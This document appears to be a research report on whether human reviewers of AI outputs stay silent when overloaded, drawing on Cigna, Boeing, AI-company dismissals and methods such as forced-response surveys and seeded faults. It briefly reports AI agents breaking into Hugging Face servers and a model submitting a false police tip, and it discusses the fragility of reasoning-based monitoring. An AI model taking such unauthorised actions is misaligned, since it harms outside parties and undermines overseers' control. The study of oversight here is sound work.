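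The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software flagged bills whose treatment and diagnosis did not match Cigna's list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Another doctor's scorecard showed 121,000 denials in two months. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had under ten seconds for each.

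Cigna (2023) called such reporting misleading. It said that PxDx was simple software for matching codes, not an algorithm or artificial intelligence, and that the software applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received. In a fuller statement, Cigna said that the system automatically paid 94% of the claims it handled, that medical directors reviewed those whose codes did not match, and that the directors had no incentive to deny claims. These points are relevant to how much harm the system did, but they don't explain how a doctor reviews a claim in 1.2 seconds. ProPublica reports that the company did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

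The system was more than ten years old when the story appeared. The information came from internal documents and former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously, two of them because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. One patient, himself a doctor, had also grown suspicious of a vaguely worded letter refusing to pay for his vitamin D test. He appealed until an outside reviewer found the test justified.

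But Cigna's management already knew how fast the doctors were working, because it received their speeds in monthly scorecards. Some executives had asked early on whether the denials were lawful, and a former official said that the legal department approved the idea. The executive who built the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors. The company avoided this by deciding that the doctors did not need to review each one, and patients and at least some regulators didn't know. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors "truly rubber-stamping the output" would find it difficult to comply with state law.

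The courts have not settled the dispute. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, found that three of the six plaintiffs had not had their insurance claims denied through PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let the allegations of breach of duty and unfair competition continue because Cigna's terms called for a doctor to judge medical need. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, and a trial was scheduled for November 2027.

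*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, who kept checking. She had spent nearly 15 years there reviewing cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. Day said that the nurses' files increasingly contained errors, such as the wrong patient or the wrong body part, and that correcting them took time. She cleared fewer cases than many of her peers. In late 2020, by her account, her bosses told her to work faster or risk dismissal, and they did not want to hear about the mistakes. This is one former employee's version of events, but it fits the prediction that speed targets make a careful reviewer look like a poor performer.

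### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work. At Boeing, these employees judge for the FAA whether a design meets the safety rules, while the company pays their salaries.

In November 2016, while seeking approval for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the survey to the US House transportation committee, which published the figures in its investigation of the aircraft. By then two of the planes had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

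Two years before the first crash, Boeing surveyed its own checkers and found that nearly three in ten respondents were worried about reporting pressure, though they were willing to say so in a questionnaire. Congress and the regulator saw no adequate response. The survey doesn't show that pressure led anyone to approve the design fault behind the crashes, or that the employees had too much to check.

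In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interfering with these employees, but that retaliation remained possible, particularly through decisions about pay and whom to furlough.

### How far the cases carry over to AI reviewers

Auditing is the closest match to AI oversight in how the work is organised. Auditors and code reviewers both sign off on checks that their managers can't easily repeat, and both work under time limits set by someone else. However, much of the evidence comes from junior auditors in Ireland in the 1990s, and it concerns professionals who have a licence to protect. An AI company can use these studies to understand how its reviewers might respond when they can't keep up, but not to estimate how many would respond that way.

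Auditing also differs from code review in its records. An audit firm keeps time sheets and a signed list of tests, so its staff have to falsify something to hide a shortage. A code approval log usually includes neither, so a reviewer can mislead management without writing anything false, which probably makes a shortage easier to hide.

Unrecorded hours can also hide an overload only while it is small. Take the ten reviewers who could give 18 minutes to each of 200 changes in a six-hour day. If the volume grows by 10% a week, each reviewer needs an extra 36 minutes a day after one week to keep spending 18 minutes on each change, and nearly three extra hours a day after four weeks. Conscientious reviewers might work late for that first month, and managers would think the team was coping. Soon afterwards, even working late every evening would not be enough. If AI reviewers behave like auditors,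 the most dedicated of them would conceal the problem during the weeks when it was easiest to fix.

On the surface, the Cigna case is the most similar to AI oversight, because people approved a machine's verdicts in bulk. It applies to companies that have quietly decided that human approval is a formality. A reviewer there who reports having two seconds per item tells management nothing new, but outsiders need that information. The case is a poor guide to companies whose managers sincerely believe that the reviews are happening.

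Boeing's certifiers are most like the safety testers inside an AI company, who judge a product that their employer is in a hurry to release. The certifiers acted under the authority of a government regulator that expected to hear from them. Most AI safety testers have no such regulator, so they may feel the same pressure with less support. But the survey suggests that an employer can learn about pressure by asking its staff, even those who are afraid to report it.

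## What is known about speaking up inside AI companies?

Nobody appears to have published a study of silence among the people who check AI systems at the companies that build them. The evidence consists of a few public disputes and resignations, some incidents that companies were slow to notice or report, and surveys of ordinary employees who use AI at work. Hardly any of this evidence concerns reviewers who had too much to check.

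### Exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team researching how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike then wrote on Twitter that the company had lost its way on safety and, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI*, had starved the team of resources. This resembles a capacity report, since Leike was saying that a safety team couldn't do its job with what it had. But the team did research rather than review a queue of outputs. Leike may have raised the problem with management earlier, but the public heard about it only after he resigned.

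Others who left had a reason to stay silent, because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi was still following the fallout in June. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up equity he had already earned so that he could speak critically, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

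In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

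Employees rarely announce that they are withholding concerns, as these employees did. But they felt unable to tell the public, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop anyone from telling their own manager that checks are failing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. People bound by such agreements could hardly have offered many, but without details nobody can tell whether any of the withheld concerns were about failed checks.

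### Resignations and open letters in 2026

Several safety staff have since resigned in public. Within about a week in February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some posted long farewells on social media, and one wrote an article in the *New York Times*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) notes that their reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, published a letter warning that the world was in peril. 10News reports that he also complained, in very general terms, about the company's conduct, saying he found it difficult to make sure its principles really guided what it did.

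Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention. He had worked there as a researcher for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. He then wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His reported warnings concern the danger of advanced AI and the race to build it, not staff who can't keep up with what they have to check, so his case is weak evidence about whether an overloaded reviewer would speak up.

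After the warning, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, though one senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The New York City Council invited Coxon and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on 5 October. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the council was also considering a bill to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for violations. Such a scheme would pay nothing to a reviewer whose employer had broken no rule.

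Current employees have also spoken out. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the risk of extinction and used their own names. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, had signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Two years earlier, only 13 people had signed the letter about confidentiality.

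Staff at these companies will criticise their industry in public, at least when many colleagues do the same, but that doesn't show that they report failures in their own work. Someone who says that AI could end humanity isn't accusing a particular colleague or admitting to a careless approval, and much of the industry's leadership agrees with them. Sherf and colleagues found that how often employees speak up has little to do with how much they withhold. An engineer could therefore sign the July letter and still not report the files that went unread that week.

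### How long bad news takes to get out

Companies also learn of some problems late because nobody noticed them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026) on 10 August complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

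OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, released a detailed report in late August, in which it described the investigation as brief. In a letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) suggested that OpenAI might have limited the audit. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators wider access. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' earlier activity and notifying other organisations the agents had affected.

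Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and, *Fortune* reported, later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

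A delay like this can have three parts:

- the time until a person notices the event
- the time until that person tells someone who can act
- the time until the company tells outsiders

Employee silence lengthens only the part of the delay after someone notices the event, but outsiders usually see only the total. In a 60-day delay, the event might have gone unnoticed for 55 days before the report moved quickly through the company. Or somebody might have noticed after five days and kept quiet for most of the remaining 55. The company needs better monitoring in the first case, while in the second it needs to find out why an employee didn't speak.

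Neither company's delay is evidence that an overseer kept quiet. OpenAI failed to detect its incident for several days, and the criticism of Anthropic does not distinguish delays in detection from delays in reporting. If companies published the date an employee first noticed each incident, outsiders could begin to separate the two.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Korbak as METR's technical point of contact. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

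A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". Until then, they said, staff could raise safety concerns, disagree openly and consult independent experts. If conduct that was normal one month could get people dismissed the next, everyone who remained would have to guess what was allowed.

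In posts on X, each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given. The table combines the explanations in the letter with those posts, as Forlini and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report them.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
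| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, IT had not removed it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

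The three also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information* about OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such models. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

OpenAI rejects their account. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a 9 October statement in which the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their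 work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did, and METR declined to comment to NPR. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their request doesn't establish that the three were whistleblowers or that the company retaliated against them. An employer may have good reasons not to publish details about individual staff, but without those details outsiders are left with a general accusation from one side and fairly specific denials from the other.

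The three said that remaining staff were afraid, but this is also hard to assess because nobody has published a survey of those staff. The fear could be real even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees respond to what they believe happened, as with the rumours that Morrison and Milliken described. OpenAI has confirmed the dismissals but not the conduct that led to them.

### Was the warning about oversight?

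Korbak and colleagues come closer than Coxon to saying that oversight may become impossible. They warn in their letter that it is getting harder to monitor the most advanced models for bad behaviour, which people do largely by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They write that the industry doesn't yet know how to develop models safely without monitoring them, and that companies should not make monitoring harder as long as they rely on it for safety. If the written reasoning stops being informative, hiring more reviewers will not help much.

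But OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has given this warning publicly. The letter quotes him as saying that this kind of monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The research leader also wrote in the memo that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. An OpenAI employee could evidently hold and express this view. That fits the company's claim that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns. It also fits Korbak and Balesni's account that, when OpenAI dismissed them, they were told the problem was how, or how much, they talked to outsiders.

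The distinction between speaking to insiders and speaking to outsiders matters a lot for a reviewer with 160 changes to approve in a day. Telling the team lead that nobody reads the test files sends no information outside the company. If staff think the dismissals were for outside contacts, they have little reason to think that talking to the team lead has become riskier. But if they think the dismissals were punishment for being troublesome, as Wang suggested in her posts, they may avoid that conversation too.

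Talking to an outside auditor is more clearly affected. Altman has promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI says it stands by that commitment. However, approval logs don't show how carefully anyone checked, so auditors would probably have to learn that from the reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't know what they may tell an auditor is likely to say less than the rules allow. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, which would help reviewers whichever side is right about the dismissals.

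### Surveys of people who use AI at work

Surveys reach employees who never resign or publish a letter, but the available ones cover ordinary workplaces, not AI companies in particular. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, ran the most relevant one. According to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, Writer surveyed 2,400 executives and employees, who HRreview says were in the UK. Of the employees, 28% had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten said they felt unsafe raising such problems inside the company because they feared retaliation.

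The employees who saw a harmful output and those who felt unsafe reporting one may be largely different people. If the two answers were unrelated, about 8% of employees (0.28 × 0.30) would fall into both groups, but the true share could be anything from zero to 28%. Some people report problems despite being afraid, so those who felt unsafe did not necessarily keep quiet.

HRreview contrasts the three in ten with the 90% of executives who believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because if 70% of employees feel safe, an executive who says employees are comfortable is right about most of them. Still, the figures suggest that few executives were thinking of the employees who do not feel safe, whom they are also least likely to hear from.

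Employees also hide how they use AI. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a 2025 survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 57% of employees had concealed their use of AI, 66% had relied on its output without properly evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes because of it. The article doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, so "concealed" could mean anything from not mentioning an AI spelling check to passing off an AI-written report as one's own work.

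Most of these employees use AI but don't formally oversee it. Still, the 66% admitted to researchers that they had accepted work they hadn't checked, much as the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey did. Concealing AI use also hinders reviewers who check AI-written code more deeply, because they can't tell which code AI wrote.

A third survey suggests that management sometimes already knows. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy EY in the United States, in which 47% of people who make decisions about AI knew that their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. "Bypassed" might mean a late form or a skipped safety test, but any decision-makers who knowingly skipped a check are in much the same position as Cigna's managers.

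All three survey sponsors have something to gain from worrying results. KPMG and EY advise companies on managing AI, and Writer sells tools that an employer can approve in place of the ones staff use secretly. This may have influenced which questions they asked and which answers they publicised, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Why public cases can't show how common silence is

The people in these disputes are known because they spoke publicly. Public cases therefore leave out overseers who notice that reviews have become cursory and say nothing. They also leave out those who speak up successfully, such as an overseer who tells a manager and gets two more reviewers.

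Suppose 100 overseers at each of two companies notice that they can no longer oversee the AI properly. At the first company, 90 tell a manager who fixes the problem, five say nothing, and five resign in public. At the second, five tell a manager who listens, 90 say nothing, and five resign in public. Newspapers would report five resignations from each company, and readers could not tell at which company most overseers had stayed silent.

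People who go public are unrepresentative of those who notice problems. Several were researchers with a professional reputation and an audience on X, and Kokotajlo and Coxon could afford to give up equity. A contractor paid to score a model's answers usually has none of these advantages. Journalists are also more likely to report a warning about human extinction than a complaint about a long review queue, so staff may raise concerns about ordinary overload more often than the public record shows.

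Companies control much of the rest of the record. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals at OpenAI show that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since leaks and departing staff also inform the public, but a company can choose which internal complaints to describe. For example, Anthropic wrote that human review had become a bottleneck, so somebody must have measured the problem or reported it to people with the authority to publish. The statement does not show whether reviewers spoke up early or management inferred the problem from the growing queue.

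## How can silence among overseers be measured?

A company's own count of reports can't show how many overseers stay silent either. Suppose a company with 100 reviewers receives four reports in a year that checking no longer works. That number depends on the share of reviewers whose checking has failed (*p*), the share of those who have noticed (*a*), and the share of those who speak up once they have noticed (*s*):

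reports = 100 × *p* × *a* × *s*

Management can't tell from the number of reports how many reviewers have become unable to oversee the AI. In a team of 100 reviewers, if five have this problem, all five notice and four speak up, management gets four reports. It also gets four if 80 have the problem, half of them notice and one in ten of those speaks up. A rise to twelve reports the following year could mean either that the reviews have got worse or that the reviewers have become more candid.

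A company can't measure silence just by listening to what people say in meetings. Knoll counts people as silent if they voice agreement while privately disagreeing, so a reviewer who assures the team lead that reviews are on track may be withholding as much as a colleague who says nothing. The company has to ask staff in a way that makes honesty safe, observe what they do, or test how many faults they catch.

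### Questionnaires about silence

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) introduced a questionnaire that covers three motives for silence. *Do I Hear the Whistle…?* (Knoll and van Dick, 2013) added a fourth, self-interest. Its questionnaire lists twelve reasons that complete the sentence "I remained silent at work…", three for each motive, and respondents rate each reason from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently). *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work*, a Swedish study, used a shorter questionnaire on the same four motives.

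| Motive | Item from Van Dyne and colleagues | Item from the Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation | "I passively keep ideas about solutions to problems to myself" | "nothing would have changed anyway" |
| Fear | "I do not speak up and suggest ideas for change, based on fear" | "fear of negative consequences" |
| Protecting others | "I refuse to divulge information that might harm the organization" | "I did not want to embarrass others" |

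Researchers usually judge such questionnaires by Cronbach's alpha, which is normally between 0 and 1 and is higher when people answer the items on one motive consistently. Many treat 0.7 as the minimum. According to *Organizational Silence as a Mediator Between Ethical Nursing Competence and Perceptions*, Van Dyne and colleagues reported no reliability figures when they developed their questionnaire, but a later Korean version scored between 0.85 and 0.92. *Exploring the Impact of Authentic Leadership on Nurses' Organisational Citizenship Behaviour* reported 0.80 for resignation, 0.77 for fear and 0.74 for protecting others. The Swedish study reported 0.77 for resignation and 0.76 for fear, with only two items for each.

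These figures are respectable, but alpha doesn't show whether people answered truthfully. If every reviewer understated their silence by one point on each item, alpha would not change.

Each questionnaire also has a gap when used with overseers. The item about information that might harm the organisation doesn't specify who is asking for it, so a reviewer who tells the manager everything but tells journalists nothing could score high for silence. In Knoll and van Dick's questionnaire, people first think of times when colleagues or supervisors acted in a wrong, inefficient or otherwise problematic way. Someone whose own approvals are the problem may therefore truthfully answer "never".

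A third questionnaire, developed from employees' open-ended answers, distinguishes six motives for silence, including diffidence and disengagement. Diffidence may well describe reviewers who suspect that checking has failed but don't trust their own judgement. This questionnaire too is better at showing why people keep quiet than how many do. Nine of the 76 studies in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* used the questionnaire by Van Dyne and colleagues, which the review lists among measures of the causes and consequences of silence.

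Silence scores are hard to compare between contractors in different countries. In *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) gave the four-motive questionnaire to 8,222 employees in 33 countries. The four motives could be told apart in every country, but people in different countries used the answer scale differently, so raw averages were not strictly comparable. A company can more safely compare the scores of contractors in one country with the same group's scores a year later than with scores from contractors elsewhere.

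### Questions that protect the person answering

Survey researchers can ask about embarrassing conduct without learning for certain whether any one person engaged in it. In a forced-response survey, each reviewer rolls a die that nobody else sees before answering a question such as "In the past month, did you approve any work without examining it?" Those who roll a one say "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who roll a six say "no". Everyone else answers truthfully.

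Suppose 600 reviewers take part and 240 of them, or 40%, say "yes". The die forced about 100 people to say "yes" and another 100 to say "no". The other 400 answered truthfully, and 140 of them must have said "yes", which is 35%. As a formula:

true rate = (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.35

The protection is only partial. In this example, about 73% of the people who said "yes" have in fact approved work without examining it, compared with about 10% of those who said "no". A manager who saw the individual answers could not prove that anyone had done this, but would learn whom to suspect, so the company should never receive those answers.

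A list experiment estimates how many people have done something sensitive without asking anyone about it separately. The researchers divide reviewers at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four plus "I approved work without examining it". If the averages are 1.90 and 2.25, the difference of 0.35 implies that 35% of reviewers have approved work without examining it. The method fails for a reviewer to whom all four harmless statements apply, because answering "five" would reveal that the sensitive one applies too.

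Both methods need more people than a direct question, because the die and the harmless statements add random variation. The table shows how many people would have to answer for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, if the true rate is 35%.

| Method | Answers needed | Margin of error with 300 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 350 | 5 points |
| Forced response | 830 | 8 points |
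| List experiment | about 6,800 | 24 points |

The figure for the list experiment assumes that the number of harmless statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing statements on which people's totals vary less would reduce the figure, but probably not enough to make the method workable with one company's reviewers. A forced-response survey is more practical. A direct question gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate may be wrong if people lie.

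Reviewers can also ignore the die and answer "no" regardless. If one in ten does this, the share of "yes" answers falls from 40% to 36% and the estimate from 35% to 29%. If every reviewer answered "no", the formula would give −25%, an impossible result that would at least show that the survey had failed.

### Watching people decide whether to speak

Researchers can measure silence without relying on self-reports by giving people a reason to speak up and observing whether they do. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) did this in three laboratory studies, reported in *Walking the Plank*. Participants thought the research was about creativity and had to help test ideas for using a wooden plank. The instructions stated a maximum load well below most adults' weight. A research assistant then prepared to sit on the plank or, in the last study, to walk across it between two chairs. Participants didn't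 know that the plank was strong enough, and the researchers recorded whether they objected.

In the first study, some of the 129 participants were warned about the load. Of those warned, 40% spoke up, compared with 20% of the others. But the researchers couldn't tell whether those who stayed silent had held back a concern or weren't worried. In the next two studies, they asked participants afterwards whether they had been concerned.

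| | Second study (sitting) | Third study (walking) |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned and spoke up | 12 | 26 |
| Concerned and stayed silent | 16 | 25 |
| Unconcerned and spoke up | 8 | 7 |
| Unconcerned and stayed silent | 32 | 17 |

Among participants who had a concern, 57% in the second study and 49% in the third said nothing. In the second study, two thirds of all the people who stayed quiet had no concern. If the researchers had counted everyone who said nothing as withholding a concern, their count would have been three times the true number.

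Participants also misreported what they had just done. In the second study, 23% were wrong about whether they had raised a concern, mostly because they claimed to have spoken when they hadn't, and in the third 19% were wrong. In the first study, the researchers asked three general questions about speaking up, adapted from an established questionnaire, and the answers did not correlate with whether people had actually spoken. This is a serious problem for silence questionnaires, which ask people to remember months of work rather than the few minutes these participants had to remember.

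We can infer little about AI overseers from the exact percentages. Most participants were students, nobody's job was at stake, and the margin of error on the 49% is about 14 points either way. Noort and colleagues also measured concern after the event, when someone who had kept quiet might prefer to say they hadn't been worried. If that happened often, the true rate of silence was higher than the measured rate.

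Measuring only whether someone spoke or stayed silent can also miss hints. In *The sounds of safety silence*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) used the plank experiment again, with 404 people, to study muted safety voice, in which a person talks around a danger without naming it. A reviewer who writes "these changes are getting big" in the team chat may be doing the same. A count of formal reports misses such remarks. A company could search the chat for them, but staff who found out would probably make the remarks somewhere else.

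### What cockpit recordings add

Recordings of real emergencies let researchers study silence without relying on faulty memories or artificial danger. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018, containing 14,128 turns of conversation among the flight crews. At least one crew member raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and in one of those two a bomb had destroyed the plane. In the average transcript, crew members raised a hazard in 14% of their turns.

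This doesn't mean that pilots rarely stay silent, because an accident counted if anyone made a single remark, even the captain, who had nobody in the cockpit to fear. The researchers chose not to count a missing remark as silence, since they couldn't know who had been worried. They also had no transcripts of flights on which somebody spoke up and prevented a crash. Pilots who think they are about to die also have a reason to speak that a reviewer with a long queue lacks.

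The recordings are more informative about what happened after somebody spoke. The researchers coded whether the others acted, agreed, disagreed or ignored the remark. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings. Before one crash, a first officer remarked several times that the altimeter reading was jumping around, while the captain was busy looking for the ground. An AI company that counted only whether reviewers had spoken would miss cases like this. It could sample the concerns reviewers have raised and record what the manager did about each. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* offers a method of coding such responses in natural conversation.

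### Testing the review itself

None of these methods shows whether reviewers still catch faults, but a company can test this by planting known errors, called seeded faults, among the real work. Reviewers know that the company does this but not when, and a program stops any planted fault they miss from going live. The share they catch is an estimate of how well they detect faults of that kind.

The company needs about 96 planted faults to measure a detection rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If ten reviewers together handle 1,600 changes a day and one change in 200 contains a planted fault, the team receives eight a day and reaches 96 in twelve working days. A single reviewer would need about 24 weeks. Over shorter periods, planted faults are therefore a fair test of a team, but each reviewer sees too few for a good individual test. A reviewer who normally catches half of them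 will catch three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time by chance.

In a blind second review, a second group of reviewers examines a sample of the same work, with plenty of time and without seeing the first verdict. This uses real faults instead of invented ones. Suppose the first reviewers found 30 faults in the sample, the second found 40, and 20 were the same. The first reviewers caught half of the faults that the second group found. If they also caught half of all the faults, there were about 60 in total. The two groups found 50 between them, so both missed about ten. This assumes that the two groups miss faults independently. If they tend to miss the same subtle faults, there are more than 60, and the first reviewers caught less than half.

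Companies can measure reading time more easily, since software can record how long a reviewer has a change open. Nobody can read 500 lines in four seconds, so flagging approvals below a minimum time exposes the most blatant rubber-stamping. But a reviewer can leave a change open for ten minutes without reading it, and an expert may rightly approve a one-word correction in seconds.

An override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is useful mainly if the company randomly assigns similar work to busy and quiet days. If reviewers reject 20% of outputs on quiet days and 5% on busy ones, workload probably explains the difference. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend a field in which the overseer justifies the decision in their own words. A blank or copied justification would be a warning sign, though a reviewer could have an AI system write something convincing.

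Staff and managers can both make these measures look better than the reviews are.

| Measure | What reviewers might do | What managers might do |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults | Warn each other, or learn what planted faults look like and search only for those | Plant obvious faults, or plant them on quiet days |
| Blind second review | Find out the first verdict and copy it | Choose easy changes, or give the second reviewers too little time |
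| Minimum reading time | Leave the change open while doing something else | Set the minimum at whatever the workload allows |
| Override rate | Reject work over trivial details | Count spelling corrections as overrides |

Managers may be harder to catch gaming a measure, because they usually choose it and report the result, so somebody outside the team's chain of command should choose the planted faults and the samples. Using several measures also helps, because a reviewer can fake review time by leaving a window open for ten minutes but can't catch a new kind of planted fault that way.

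### Estimating the unreported cases

Suppose a forced-response survey finds that 35% of reviewers have rubber-stamped work in the past year, and 5% have filed a report about it in the same period. If everyone who filed a report is among the 35%, the other 30% have said nothing. The share of affected reviewers who are silent is

(35 − 5) / 35 = 0.86, or six in seven

Because reports are so rare, this result doesn't depend much on how precise the survey is. With 300 answers, the true rate of rubber-stamping could be from about 27% to 43%, but the silent share would range only from 81% to 88%.

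What counts as a report matters far more. If another 10 of every 100 reviewers told their team lead in conversation, counting those conversations as reports lowers the silent share to 20/35, or 57%. If two of the five reports per 100 reviewers came from people who had noticed the problem in others but had not rubber-stamped anything themselves, the silent share rises to 32/35, or 91%. Some reviewers may also have said nothing because they assumed their manager knew. It would be unfair to describe them as hiding anything, so the survey should also ask whether reviewers made that assumption.

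The calculation leaves out reviewers who have not noticed that their checking has failed. Researchers can identify them by planting ten faults and comparing how many each reviewer caught with how many they think they caught.

| Planted faults caught | Reviewer's own estimate | Told a manager? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | High | No | Has not noticed |
| Few | Low | No | Knows and is silent |
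| Few | Low | Yes | Spoke, but the problem remains |
| Many | Low | No | Worries without good reason |

For example, 60 of 100 reviewers might catch fewer than half of the planted faults. Of those 60, 25 might believe they catch most of them, while the other 35 know they are missing a lot. If five of the 35 have told a manager, 30 are silent. Without the planted faults, the company would see only the five reports. If it planted faults but didn't ask reviewers to estimate how many they catch, it might accuse 55 people of hiding something when 25 of them didn't know they were missing so many.

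### A study an AI company could run

A large AI company could combine these methods in two months. It would need about 600 reviewers in 60 teams of ten, and an outside research group to hold all the individual data.

1. **Agreement.** The company promises in writing not to use any result in decisions about pay, contracts or dismissal. Reviewers learn that the researchers will plant faults in their work, and can decline to take part.
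2. **First month.** The researchers plant ten faults in each reviewer's ordinary work. For someone who approves 160 changes a day, that is about one in 320.
3. **Survey.** Reviewers estimate how many planted faults they caught. They then answer two forced-response questions, with a new roll of the die for each: whether they have rubber-stamped anything that month, and whether they have done so *and* told nobody in authority.
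4. **Second month.** Half of the teams, chosen at random, learn what share of the planted faults their team caught. The researchers compare how many reviewers in each half then send a capacity report. The other teams get their results at the end.

Asking about silence in the survey covers conversations that no log records, but the estimate is less precise. If the answers imply rates of 35% and 30%, the silent share is again six in seven, but with a margin of error of about 17 points. The plank studies suggest that some reviewers will claim to have spoken when they haven't, so the true silent share may be higher.

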